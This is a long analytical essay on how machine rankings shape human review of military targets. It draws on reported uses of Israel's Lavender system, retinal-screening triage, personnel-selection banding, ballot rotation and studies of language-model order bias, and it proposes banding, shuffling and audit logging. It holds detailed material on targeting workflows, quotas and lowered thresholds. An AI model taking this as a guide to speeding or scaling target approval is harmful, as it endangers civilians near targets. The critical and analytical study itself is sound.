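The researchers would show each test file as "rank 5" to a random half of the reviewers and as "rank 80" to the other half, and everyone would open the files in the same sequence. For each file,

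effect of displayed rank = P(approved | shown as rank 5) − P(approved | shown as rank 80)

A further group would see no ranks at all, to provide a baseline.

Some files should describe valid targets, and others should contain a flaw that a careful reader could find, such as a recent photograph of a playground beside a supposed headquarters. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether reviewers trusted the high-ranked files more or read them more closely. The invented approval rates below illustrate the difference.

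| | Valid, rank 5 | Valid, rank 80 | Flawed, rank 5 | Flawed, rank 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers trust a high rank | 90% | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Reviewers read high-ranked files more closely | 90% | 80% | 20% | 30% |

Trust and closer reading produce the same result for valid files. They can be told apart only with flawed files, where trust leads to more wrongful approvals at the top and closer reading leads to fewer.

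Random ranks carry no information, so reviewers might notice that flawed files turn up at rank 5 as often as at rank 80 and start to ignore the ranks, as Epstein and Robertson's results suggest. The researchers could reduce this problem by starting with a practice session in which the ranking was reasonably accurate. In the main session, they could leave most files at the rank the software had given them and randomize the ranks of only a few test files.

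Researchers could use the same materials to fill the other gaps in the existing studies. They could have some reviewers work a full shift and require others to approve thirty targets by the end of the day. They could also train a randomly chosen half of the reviewers in how such software fails, to test whether training explains the West Point result.

Another group could choose which files to open but would not have time to open them all. If rank made a large difference in this group but none among reviewers who had to open every file, the main problem would be that low-ranked files went unread.

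## When capacity runs out before the list does

A low-ranked file can miss approval even if every reviewer judges fairly. Suppose 100 equally valid targets are waiting, and the staff have time to review 40 before the commander needs an answer. They start at the top, approve 80% of the files they open, and send back the rest because evidence is missing.

| Rank | Targets | Reviewed | Approved | Share of all targets approved |
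|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 41–100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The target at rank 40 had an 80% chance of approval and the one at rank 41 had no chance, although the two were equally valid and nobody misread a file or trusted the software too much. If the staff had drawn 40 files by lot, they would have approved the same number of targets, about 32, but every target would have had the same 32% chance.

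Time to review ten more files would add about eight approvals, all of them between ranks 41 and 50.

### Too few weapons or too few approvals

The JIPTL needs a cut line when it holds more targets than the force can engage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that this may happen, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says that it usually does.

The line marks how far down the list resources are expected to reach if the force works through the targets in priority order. A target above it may not be attacked because the aircraft were diverted to a time-sensitive target, and one below it may be attacked because priorities have changed or more aircraft have become available. Both publications warn that the line does not guarantee that any particular target will or will not be attacked.

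A target below the cut line has normally already passed validation, so it loses its place in one day's attacks but not its chance of a review. The U.S. Air Force also wants staff to tell whoever nominated a target when it isn't attacked, whatever the reason, so that it can be considered for a later list.

In the example, the staff have had time to approve 32 targets. If the force can strike only 20, weapons are the limit. Twelve approved targets have to wait, and extra reviewers wouldn't increase the number of strikes. If the force can strike 50, review time is the limit. More aircraft wouldn't help, and a commander who wants more strikes has a reason to press the staff for faster approvals.

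Priority also affects what kind of weapon a target gets. Bombs that can penetrate deep underground are scarce, and the U.S. Air Force reserves them for targets that need them and rank high enough to justify the expense.

A target's rank can also affect planning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve detailed weapons analysis for prioritized targets, which include every target on the nomination lists or the JIPTL, so a depot at rank 140 formally qualifies as much as a radar station at rank 12. But if the weapons analysts were also short of time and started at the top, the radar station would get a more careful plan as well as a better chance of being attacked. If the force attacked the depot anyway, it might do so with a rougher estimate of the damage to the depot's surroundings.

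At the start of the war in Gaza, Israel seems to have been shorter of approved targets than of bombs. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, as the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* later described it. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. By November 10, 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war, credits AI with overcoming the shortage of approved targets.

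*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute, a defense research institute in London, mentions a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day. If a proper review took one person half an hour, reviewing them all would take 1,500 hours a day, or 188 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, it would take just under 17 hours, which two people could nearly finish in one shift.

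### Lavender and the threshold that moved

The figure of 20 seconds comes from the best-known account of how Israel's military used Lavender. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a joint investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said they normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure it was a man.

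At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 in 206 hours, while half-hour reviews would take 18,500 hours. If reviews can be that short, review time hardly limits the number of approvals. But checking that the target is male could not have caught most of the errors the officers described. They said the system sometimes marked police officers, civil defense workers, or people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, many of whom were presumably men.

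Abraham says Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Staff chose a threshold, and people rated above it became potential targets. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold".

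A daily quota sets a minimum number of targets, whereas the capacity limit in the example of 100 targets sets a maximum. Reviewers who can handle 40 files a day will review only 25 if that is how many meet the usual standard. But if staff must produce 40 targets a day and only 25 people are above the usual threshold, they can meet the quota by lowering the threshold until 15 more qualify. Someone with a rating of 85 might then be safe on Monday and a target on Tuesday, although nothing about that person had changed.

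The people added last are also the ones the software is least sure about. In the invented numbers below, 10% of the 50 people rated 90 or above are not militants, compared with 30% of the 50 rated in the 80s and 60% of the 50 rated in the 70s.

| Targets demanded | Threshold | People wrongly marked | Error rate overall | Error rate among the last 50 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
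| 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 30% |
| 150 | 70 | 50 | 33% | 60% |

A test of the system at a threshold of 90 would therefore greatly overstate its accuracy for the people added at 70. Abraham reports that the army approved the wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found Lavender 90% accurate. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 marked people, 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. But B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number depended on where staff set the threshold, so the error rate among the 37,000 may have been higher than in the sample.

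Moving the JIPTL's cut line down has a milder effect than lowering Lavender's threshold. The next targets on the JIPTL are less important than the ones above them, but a board has already found them lawful to attack. In Abraham's account, Lavender rated how likely a person was to be a militant, so each reduction in the threshold made the next person added more likely to be a civilian.

In this account, a low priority didn't protect people, as it would have if their files had simply waited for review. One officer said checking a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time, but checking a junior militant was not. Another said the army preferred unguided bombs for alleged junior militants because precision bombs were expensive and in short supply. People near the least important targets would therefore have faced the least review and the least precise weapons.

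### How much of this account is established?

The Israeli military rejects this. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is just a database, and that the clear majority of the munitions in its strikes are precision-guided.

In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, according to Abraham, who obtained footage. The officer said "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people make the final decisions. His description is hard to reconcile with the denial of any predictive system. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the software was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

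The lecture is good evidence that the unit had a ranked list of people with a cutoff, but not that anyone lowered the cutoff to meet demand or that reviews took 20 seconds. Each of those claims comes from one anonymous officer, who in the case of the 20 seconds was describing their own practice. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems.

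The later film *NAZA* adds testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Abraham is one of the filmmakers, and the film also uses earlier investigative reporting, so it isn't an independent check on his article. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that the military again denied having let AI select targets.

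### Eye photographs that no specialist would read

Hospitals are considering cutoffs too. The radiologists in the worklist studies eventually read every scan, but *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) simulated letting software clear most retinal photographs without a specialist seeing them. Three specialists in Seoul had each read all 6,904 photographs without seeing the software's results. The researchers then worked out what each specialist would have caught by reading only the flagged photographs. They counted a case as disease if the other two specialists agreed that it was.

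| Disease | Photographs a specialist would still read | Cases caught by reading all | Cases caught by reading only flagged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 7–8% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Blocked retinal vein | 12% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 14–17% | 85.7% | 84.5% |

The saving in work is large, since a specialist who read a random 8% of the photographs would find only about 8% of the cases. But the published rates imply that each specialist had caught 417 cases of diabetic retinopathy and would have missed 15 of them, because the software had called those photographs negative. Specificity, the share of healthy eyes correctly called healthy, did not change significantly for any of the three diseases.

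The researchers had set the software's thresholds on separate data so that it would catch 99% of cases. In these photographs, it flagged only about 96% of the diabetic retinopathy that all three specialists had recognized. A cutoff can therefore miss more cases than its designers intended even if nobody changes it. Results in everyday use could be worse, because the study included only photographs of adequate quality and at least one of the researchers works for VUNO, which makes the software.

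Park and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance, so a busy week at a hospital would give specialists more photographs to read but would not change which ones counted as suspicious. However, the researchers evaluated the software for only three diseases. A photograph that shows none of them may still show glaucoma, and the patient could go undiagnosed after a correct negative result if no specialist looks at the photograph for another reason.

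### A good order is better than an arbitrary one

The retinal results support the best defense of ranking, which is that staff who can open only 40 of 100 files have to choose 40 somehow. Taking the files in order of arrival also puts some targets ahead of others, for reasons that have even less to do with merit.

How much a ranking helps depends on how much the candidates differ. In the opening example, all 100 targets were equally valid, so ranking them gained nothing. Suppose only 50 are valid and reviewers always recognize which. If they picked 40 files at random, they would find about 20 valid targets and review about 20 invalid ones. If a ranking put 35 valid targets in the top 40, they would find all 35 and review only five invalid ones. The ranking would still leave 15 valid targets unread, but that is no reason to prefer random selection, which would leave about 30 unread.

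This defense is weakest close to the line. A score is an estimate, and two targets on either side of the cutoff may have nearly the same score. If the errors in the two scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, and nothing else is known about the targets, the chance that target A really is better than target B is

P(A better than B) = Φ((score of A − score of B) / (σ√2))

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in each score, and Φ is the function that converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The results below are for an error of 5 points.

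| Difference in score | Chance that the higher-scoring target is really better |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 56% |
| 5 points | 76% |
| 10 points | 92% |
| 20 points | 99.8% |

If the target at rank 40 scored 71 and the one at rank 41 scored 70, the ranking is only slightly better than a coin toss for choosing which should get the last review. Yet the first has an 80% chance of approval, while the second has none because it isn't reviewed. This is a reason to treat targets with such close scores as a single band.

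A wrong choice between two nearly equal targets would matter little to a commander, but the table assumes only that the targets' scores are nearly equal. With errors of this size, two targets whose scores are one point apart will really differ by more than 7 points, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time. The people affected may also see the cutoff differently from the person who manages the queue. Two similar patients care which of them gets a hospital's last appointment, even if the scheduler may not.

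### Mistakes below the line stay hidden

Errors in a ranking can also persist because nobody sees the cases that would reveal them. A child-welfare office might receive 100 reports of possible neglect but be able to visit only 40 families. Suppose it visits the 40 that its software ranks highest and finds neglect in 20 of them. Every case the office knows about came from the top 40, so the software appears to have found them all, but there could be more among the 60 families that nobody visited.

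| Neglected children's families among the 60 not visited | Share of all cases found | Cases that 40 random visits would find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8 |
| 15 | 57% | 14 |
| 30 | 40% | 20 |

The office's files would look the same in all three situations, even though the ranking was perfect in the first and no better than drawing lots in the last. Visiting even a few families below the line would help to tell the situations apart. Without those visits, the office might hear of a missed case later from a school or a hospital, but only if the harm became visible to someone else.

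The Seoul study avoided this problem because specialists had already read the photographs that the software cleared. A clinic using the arrangement wouldn't have those readings. It would learn about false alarms within days, since specialists would look at every flagged photograph, but it might learn about a missed case only when the patient's sight got worse.

Target reviewers would face the same imbalance. Suppose the software consistently underrates radar stations hidden in farm buildings and places them all below rank 40. Reviewers reject some of the targets at the top, and engineers can use those rejections to correct the software's false alarms, but they get no verdicts on the hidden radars because reviewers run out of time before reaching them.

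The check on Lavender that Abraham describes had a similar gap. Staff sampled people the system had marked, so they could estimate how many of them were not militants, but not how many militants the system had missed. If officers then approved nearly every man on the list without examining the intelligence, as the sources say, their approvals would have added no information about who had been wrongly marked.

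In ordinary targeting, damage assessment after a strike may reveal some mistakes. But the U.S. Air Force notes that the aircraft, sensors and analysts needed for assessment are usually limited, and suggests that operations may be more efficient if assessment concentrates on a few high-priority targets. Under that approach, staff would be less likely to discover that a building they struck had been mislabeled if it was low on the list.

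## Bands, rotation and random order as ways to separate place from priority

A target queue has to show its files in some order, but that order doesn't have to follow the software's scores exactly. When review time ran out at rank 40, a one-point difference in score could decide whether anyone read a file. Grouping files with close scores, rotating the order and shuffling it would each weaken the link between a file's place and its score. Each method also has a drawback, such as losing information in the ranking or using more of reviewers' time.

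### Bands for scores that are too close to call

A band is a group of items whose scores are too close to justify ordering them within the group. Employers have long used bands to choose among people who took the same test. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, explain the usual rule for the width, which Cascio and colleagues proposed in 1991:

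width = C × s × √(1 − r) × √2

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. The typical error in one score is s√(1 − r), and multiplying it by √2 gives the standard error of the difference between two scores. C is the number of these standard errors that must separate two people's scores before the employer treats them as different. C is usually 1.96, for 95% confidence.

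With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of one score is 3.2 points, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 4.5 and the band is 8.8 points wide. If the best applicant scored 95, everyone who scored at least 86.2 counts as equal. Applicants who scored 91 and 88 are in the band, but one who scored 86 is not.

In a target queue, a reviewer who saw only "band 1" couldn't assume that the file at rank 3 was sounder than the one at rank 9. But a band 1.96 standard errors wide hides differences that are probably real. In the earlier example, where each target's score has an error of 5 points, the band would be 13.9 points wide. Two targets 10 points apart would fall in the same band, although the higher-scoring one has a 92% chance of being better. A band one standard error wide would be 7.1 points and would separate them.

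Unreliable scores make bands very wide. By the formula, a band is wider than one standard deviation once reliability falls below about 0.87, and *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* warns that such bands are likely to include much of the applicant pool. Scherbaum, Dickson and colleagues (2018), in *Creating Test Score Bands for Assessments Involving Ratings*, give an example with a reliability of 0.45, which can happen when interviewers rate applicants. With a standard deviation of 10, the usual band would be 20.6 points wide. If the best applicant were two standard deviations above the average and scores followed a normal distribution, about half of all applicants would count as equal to the best. Scherbaum and colleagues therefore recommend bands of one standard error for ratings.

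Equal scores also do not guarantee equal merit. Aguinis and colleagues point out that most tests predict job performance only moderately well, so two people in the same band may perform very differently. They propose starting with a band of indistinguishable job performance and then finding the test scores that predict it. If a test is a poor predictor and supervisors' ratings of performance are unreliable, the band can be wider than the whole scale of the test. An armed force could use this method only if it knew how well its scores predicted the effect of an attack, and it may have few damage assessments for low-priority targets.

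The best-known objection to banding is that small score differences still matter at the edges of bands. In the hiring example, applicants with 95 and 88 count as equal, but those with 88 and 86 count as different. Schmidt argued in 1991 that this makes all banding illogical. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* (1995) acknowledges the inconsistency but replies that many common measurement systems share it. A pass mark, for example, treats 49 and 51 as different and 51 and 99 as the same. That is a fair defense of banding in general, but a target just below an edge still goes unreviewed if review time runs out there.

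*Adverse Impact and Utility* (Igou, 2018) describes fixed bands, in which the employer selects everyone in one band before moving to the next. A sliding band moves down as soon as its top scorer is selected. Once the employer hires the applicant with 95, the top score becomes 91 and the band extends down to 82.2, so the applicant with 86 is now included. The band still has an edge, but applicants just below it no longer have to wait until everyone in the first band has been selected. In a target queue, the band would slide each time reviewers finished its highest-scoring file.

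Employers must still choose among the people in a band. According to court papers on SCOCAL, a website about the California Supreme Court, a federal court approved banding in San Francisco in 1991, and the city then used secondary criteria, including race, to choose whom to promote within a band. A target queue also needs a rule for the order within each band. If the software sorts the files in a band by score, reviewers will see them in the same order as before, but without the scores.

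### Rankings that change when the input is shuffled

When a language model does the ranking, shuffling its input is a simple way to check how precise the ranking is. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) had models score passages of text for relevance, 20 at a time, and kept the passages above a fixed cutoff. They repeated this with the passages in ten random orders. Five trained versions of one model were almost equally good at ranking, but the sets each version kept from different orders had an average overlap of only 0.66 to 0.84. Overlap here is the number of passages kept both times divided by the number kept at least once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the average was 0.707.

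If two runs each kept 40 targets, an overlap of 0.707 would mean they shared about 33. The other seven on each list would have made it only because of the order in which someone entered the candidates.

GPT-5.4 also gave equal scores to nearly half of the pairs it compared, so the results depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties. In a task that used the scores to choose a preferred and a rejected response, the chosen pair changed between two input orders 49% of the time when the tie-break ignored input order, and 85% of the time when tied responses stayed in input order. A display that leaves tied targets in order of arrival would create differences in rank that the model's scores don't support.

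The direction of the effect varies, so one fixed correction wouldn't suit every model. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb had four language models compare invented resumes. All four chose the stronger resume more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), by contrast, models ranked passages less well when the relevant one did not come first, even after training on shuffled lists.

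Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, found larger effects with longer lists. They tested ten models that pick one option from a set, and counted a question as robustly correct only if the model got it right in every order they tried. One OpenAI model's robust accuracy was 98% of its average accuracy with 4 options, but 44% with 151. Part of that drop comes from the method. The researchers tried as many orders as there were options, so the model had more chances to fail on longer lists.

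Liu and colleagues removed position bias by having the model read each option with the question but without the other options. Average accuracy did not fall in a model trained this way. But such a model couldn't take into account how a target's value depends on the other targets in the same system.

None of these experiments used target files, and it is not publicly known whether a language model produces Maven's ranking. If one does, a reviewer's screen should not show a gap between rank 12 and rank 15 that disappears when engineers shuffle the input. Engineers could also average the scores from several shuffles. With ten shuffles, this raised the overlap for Frohmann and colleagues' untrained model from 0.44 to 0.71, but took ten times the computation. The variation in a target's score between shuffles would also give a minimum for the error in the band formula. The true error would be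 larger, because shuffling can't reveal an outdated map or a wrong label.

### An audit of a CV sorter

A Dutch platform for academic jobs offers hiring committees a tool that sorts CVs into three priority groups and shows a score for each CV. The committee labels some CVs as relevant or irrelevant, the tool learns from each label, and the committee makes every decision. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited the tool using 300 synthetic CVs and labels fixed in advance. No human readers took part, so the audit tested the order and not how people respond to it.

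The main measure was reading depth, the share of the pile a committee would have to read to find 95% of the relevant CVs. It was 49% in the tool's order and 95% in an arbitrary order. Half of the CVs were relevant, so the best possible result was 47.5%. Shuffling the whole queue would nearly double the reading here, which is a good argument against doing it.

The test was easier than the researchers intended. The language model that wrote the CVs had made those of stronger candidates longer, and sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best candidates at the top. Length worked less well further down, with a reading depth of 64%. The researchers then had a model write new CVs of about 700 to 800 words each. The tool still achieved a reading depth of 48%, but counting each CV's mentions of the publication venues named in the job posting now sorted the candidates almost perfectly. A test of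 target-ranking software on invented files could fail in the same way if the valid targets had thicker files.

The audit also found a problem with fixed cutoffs. To check its agreement with the committee, the tool applies fixed cutoffs to each CV's estimated probability of being relevant, which divides the CVs into four tiers. The three groups on the screen are separate, and their boundaries adjust to the pile. As the number of labels rose from 24 to 120, the estimates became more confident and spread out. The shares of CVs in the four tiers went from 0%, 56%, 40% and 4% to 31%, 24%, 17% and 29%, but the order was about as accurate as before. Its correlation with the true tiers was 0.950 at 24 labels and 0.954 at 120.

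If a target queue used fixed cutoffs, a software update could raise the scores of many files and move them into the "high priority" band without any new evidence about the targets. Accounts of Lavender describe staff getting a similar result by lowering the threshold. Engineers would have to recalculate the bands whenever they changed the model.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested an alternative to showing the best files first. The tool's "suggest next" button originally offered the CV whose relevance was least certain. In simulations with 120 labels, this raised the reading depth to 82%, compared with 69% for random suggestions and 65% with no labels. Most of the uncertain CVs were irrelevant, and the committee would otherwise have skipped them. The button now takes its suggestions from four score bands in turn.

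### What rotation does for candidates and voters

Rotation, as on ballots in Ohio and California, puts each item in each place about equally often. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025) recommends drawing the starting order with a bingo cage rather than a computer, because the public can watch the draw.

Ballot rotation is meant to be fair to candidates. Suppose that 90 of every 100 voters choose on merit and favor Garcia over Li by 48 to 42, while the other ten always pick the first name. If Li comes first on every ballot, Li wins by 52 to 48. If each comes first on half the ballots, the ten votes split evenly and Garcia wins by 53 to 47. Rotation restores the result favored by those who vote on merit, but ten of every 100 voters still choose by position.

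Rotation works on ballots because an election adds up many votes for each candidate, but a target may get only one verdict. If a reviewer approves a strike on a school too quickly because its file came first that morning, putting another file first in the afternoon doesn't correct the error. Rotation could reduce such errors only if several people reviewed the same files in different orders and the staff had a rule for combining their verdicts. Using three reviewers per file would triple the review work.

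A ranking method can treat input positions equally on average and still produce unstable rankings. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had small language models rank films and books. One correction evened out how often items from each input position reached the top five, at least in the case where the researchers examined this. But it also produced the least consistent rankings. The average correlation between rankings of the same items from different input orders was below 0.13, compared with 0.58 to 0.70 without any correction.

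Simple rotation moves the top name to the bottom each time, so most names keep the same neighbors. In an example from the Center for Civic Design, Barbara Williams would come directly after Lilian Cohen in four of five districts. In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, according to the MIT Election Lab, the state's rotation could put Senator Dan Sullivan next to a challenger named Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. If target reviewers compare each file with the last one they read, rotation would leave most of those comparisons the same from one reviewer to the next. A new shuffle for each reviewer would vary the comparisons.

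### Shuffled lists and weighted draws

The NBER decided to randomize the order of papers separately for each subscriber to its weekly email after Feenberg and colleagues found that the first paper listed attracted extra readers. Its president, Jim Poterba, announced the change in September 2015, to take effect the following week. afrakt, in *NBER randomizes*, and the UCLA Faculty Association (2015) posted the text of his message, and Quartz reported the change in *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias*. On a list of 20 papers, each would come first for about 1,150 of the 23,000 subscribers. The old order was already close to random, but everyone saw the same one, so a single paper got the whole benefit of first place each week. The new system spreads that benefit among the papers but doesn't make readers less likely to favor the one at the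 top.

Giving reviewers different file orders would also change how much of a target queue gets reviewed. Suppose two people review 100 files independently and each has time for 40. If both start at the top, they read the same 40 files. If one starts at the top and the other at the bottom, they cover 80 files, but each file gets only one reader. If each works through a separate random order, on average they cover 64 files and 16 of those get two readers. The choice depends on whether the commander worries more about unread files or about mistakes that a second reader might catch.

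Shuffling within bands keeps most of the information in the ranking. In the earlier example of 100 valid targets and time for 40 reviews, suppose ranks 31 to 50 form one band. The staff review the first 30 files and pick ten of the next 20 at random. Each file in the band then has a 40% chance of approval, instead of 80% for ranks 31 to 40 and zero for ranks 41 to 50. The expected total is still 32 approvals. *Modeling the Effects of Banding in Personnel Selection* simulated this kind of random selection for hiring, with both fixed and sliding bands.

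A reviewer could still treat the first file in a shuffled band differently from the last, perhaps because of fatigue. But the first file would no longer be first because it had the highest score. If the band showed no rank numbers, reviewers also couldn't mistake a file's rank for further evidence.

Drawing the order at random, with chances weighted by merit, avoids hard cutoffs. In the simplest version, a target's chance of first place is its score divided by the sum of all scores. The software then removes that target and repeats the draw for second place. This method can give too little weight to clear differences. A target with a score of 90 would come ahead of one with 70 in only 90/160 = 56% of draws, even though it has a 99.8% chance of being better if each score has an error of 5 points.

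A better version adds a random error to each score, about as large as the score's likely real error, and sorts the targets by the results. Each target's chance of coming first in a pair then matches its chance of being better, under the same assumptions as before. The target scored 90 almost always comes ahead of the one scored 70, while targets scored 71 and 70 come in nearly random order. Near the point where review time runs out, the chance of review falls gradually instead of dropping from certainty to zero.

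This method corrects only for random errors whose size the engineers know. Staff would still rarely review targets that the software consistently underrates, such as the radar stations hidden in farm buildings, unless they also drew some files from the whole queue. Random changes in order can also help measure how much a target's place in the queue affects approval.

### Showing urgency apart from evidence

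Some targets are too urgent to review in random order. A missile launcher that will drive away in 20 minutes has to come before a fuel depot that will still be there next week. But a single priority rank can make an urgent file look well supported, as in this invented queue.

| Rank | Target | Time left for review | Evidence of what it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missile launcher | 20 minutes | One blurred image |
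| 2 | Radar station | 2 days | Three independent sources |
| 3 | Fuel depot | 2 weeks | Two independent sources |

The launcher is first in the queue because it will soon be gone, although its file is the weakest. A reviewer who has learned that high-ranked files are usually sound may give it too little scrutiny. The queue could instead sort files by deadline and label the first one "review by 14:20", with no rank or overall score. The reviewer would find the sources in the file and judge them separately. Any confidence score could stay hidden at first, as Talbert proposes.

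Radiology gives some reason to think this could work, since the Geisinger radiologists read urgent scans first and still reported many of them as free of bleeding. But a deadline can itself create pressure to approve, so the rules would have to say that a file expires without approval if nobody finishes the review in time. Who sets the deadline would also matter, because software that assigned a false urgent deadline to a doubtful target would bring the old problem back.

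Military value would also need separate treatment, since commanders are entitled to put a headquarters before a supply store. For targets without a close deadline, the staff could group the files into bands by value and shuffle them within each band. Time-sensitive targets would go into a separate queue, ordered by deadline. No published experiment seems to have tested such a display on target reviewers, so its effect on their verdicts is uncertain.

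### Would it be right to shuffle a live queue?

Many people would object to any use of chance in deciding whom to attack. People who live near a target can't consent to a lottery and gain nothing from it. Soldiers could also die because a threat to them came late in a shuffled list. In the LungIMPACT trial, researchers randomly chose the days on which software could move chest X-rays forward, but they hoped to help the patients, and staff still reported the other X-rays.

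Randomizing the order of review does not randomize who is attacked if every file must meet the same standard. But position bias would mean that the standard reviewers apply varies slightly with a file's place in the queue, so shuffling could expose some people to a hasty approval by chance.

The usual order by score has the same flaw. If scores of 71 and 70 are indistinguishable, always listing the target with 71 first exposes the people near it to more of whatever risk comes with the earlier position, for no good reason. Sorting by file number or arrival time is no fairer. Shuffling is therefore easiest to defend within bands, where the software has no sound basis for an order, and hardest to defend between them, where it would override the commander's priorities.

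False ranks belong only in exercises with invented files. An experimenter who showed a live target as "rank 5" when the software had ranked it 80th would be giving the reviewer false evidence about a decision to kill. In exercises, reviewers may check less carefully because they know that no strike will follow, or more carefully if they know that someone is watching. That is a reason to interpret the results cautiously, but not to move the experiment to live targets.

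If a commander approved shuffling within bands, the staff should remove the rank numbers, tell reviewers what the order means and keep time-sensitive targets out of the shuffle. They should also save a copy of each list as the reviewer saw it. The Center for Civic Design warns that a computer won't produce the same random order twice. Without a saved copy, someone investigating a mistaken strike couldn't tell which files the reviewer had seen first.

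## How to test approval records for dependence on machine rank

Even without position bias, reviewers would approve more targets near the top of a well-ranked queue than near the bottom. In the two invented queues below, reviewers approve the same numbers of targets for different reasons.

| | Valid, top 50 | Approved, top 50 | Valid, bottom 50 | Approved, bottom 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, careful reviewers | 45 | 45 | 25 | 25 |
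| Worthless ranking, trusting reviewers | 35 | 45 | 35 | 25 |

In the first queue, the reviewers make no mistakes. In the second, because they trust the ranking, they approve ten invalid targets in the top half and refuse ten valid ones in the bottom half. An investigator with only ranks and verdicts would see the same approval rates in both queues, 90% in the top half and 50% in the bottom. Equal rates in the two halves wouldn't show that the reviewers were unaffected by rank either, since the bottom half of a good ranking should get fewer approvals.

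### What the record has to contain

An approval record is a log of what a reviewer saw, in what order and for how long, and what the reviewer decided. Three lines of one might look like this:

| Place shown | Score | Reviewer | Opened at | Open for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 72 | R4 | 15:41 | 6 minutes | Approved |
| 40 | 71 | R4 | 15:47 | 5 minutes | Refused |
| 41 | 70 | None | Never | None | None |

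The first column has to record each target's position on the reviewer's screen, which can differ from the software's ranking if the reviewer sorted the list by type of target. An investigator can use the scores to find neighboring targets that the software scored nearly equally. The opening times show the order in which the reviewer read the entries, and the reviewer's code lets the investigator account for some reviewers being stricter than others.

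The time a file stayed open is only a rough measure of care, though an approval after 12 seconds is still worth knowing about. Six minutes may include a phone call, and if supervisors judged reviewers by how long they kept files open, some would leave them open while doing something else.

Records of unopened files are the easiest to lose. If the log listed an unopened file at rank 41 as refused, reviewers would seem to be strict with low-ranked targets. If the log included only opened files, it would not show that the staff had run out of time. A file that a reviewer sends back for more evidence also needs its own label.

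The record should also include the version of the ranking software and a copy of the file as it stood at the time, because later updates can change both.

### Equal targets in unequal places

To measure the effect of rank, an investigator needs equally good files that reviewers saw in different places. The software can create them by tossing a coin for each pair of neighbors, such as ranks 11 and 12, and swapping the two files if it lands tails. Over many pairs,

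effect of one place = approval rate in the upper place − approval rate in the lower place

The coin flip makes the files in the two places equally good on average. This method is a milder version of the swaps that Joachims and colleagues used to estimate examination in their click model. It assumes that the verdict on one file doesn't affect the verdict on the next, which may be false if reviewers compare each file with the previous one.

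The main weakness of swapping neighbors is that it can barely detect a gradual effect. If approval of equally good files declines evenly from 80% at rank 1 to 75% at rank 51, moving a file one place changes its approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The test would work better for an advantage concentrated at rank 1, like the one on ballots. Shuffling all the files within a band moves them further, and a live shuffle is also easiest to defend there.

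Page breaks offer a way to test for position bias without shuffling the files. Suppose a screen shows 25 files and reviewers must click to see the next page. The file at rank 25 is usually only slightly better than the one at rank 26, so a large drop in approvals between them would suggest that position influenced the reviewers.

| Rank | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
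| Approved | 82% | 81% | 80% | 71% | 70% | 69% |

Approval falls by one point per rank on each page, so without the page break we would expect 79% at rank 26. The page break therefore lowered approval there by 8 points, to 71%. If the log shows that reviewers opened every file on the first page but only 90% of those on the second, the unopened files explain the whole drop, because 90% of 79% is 71%.

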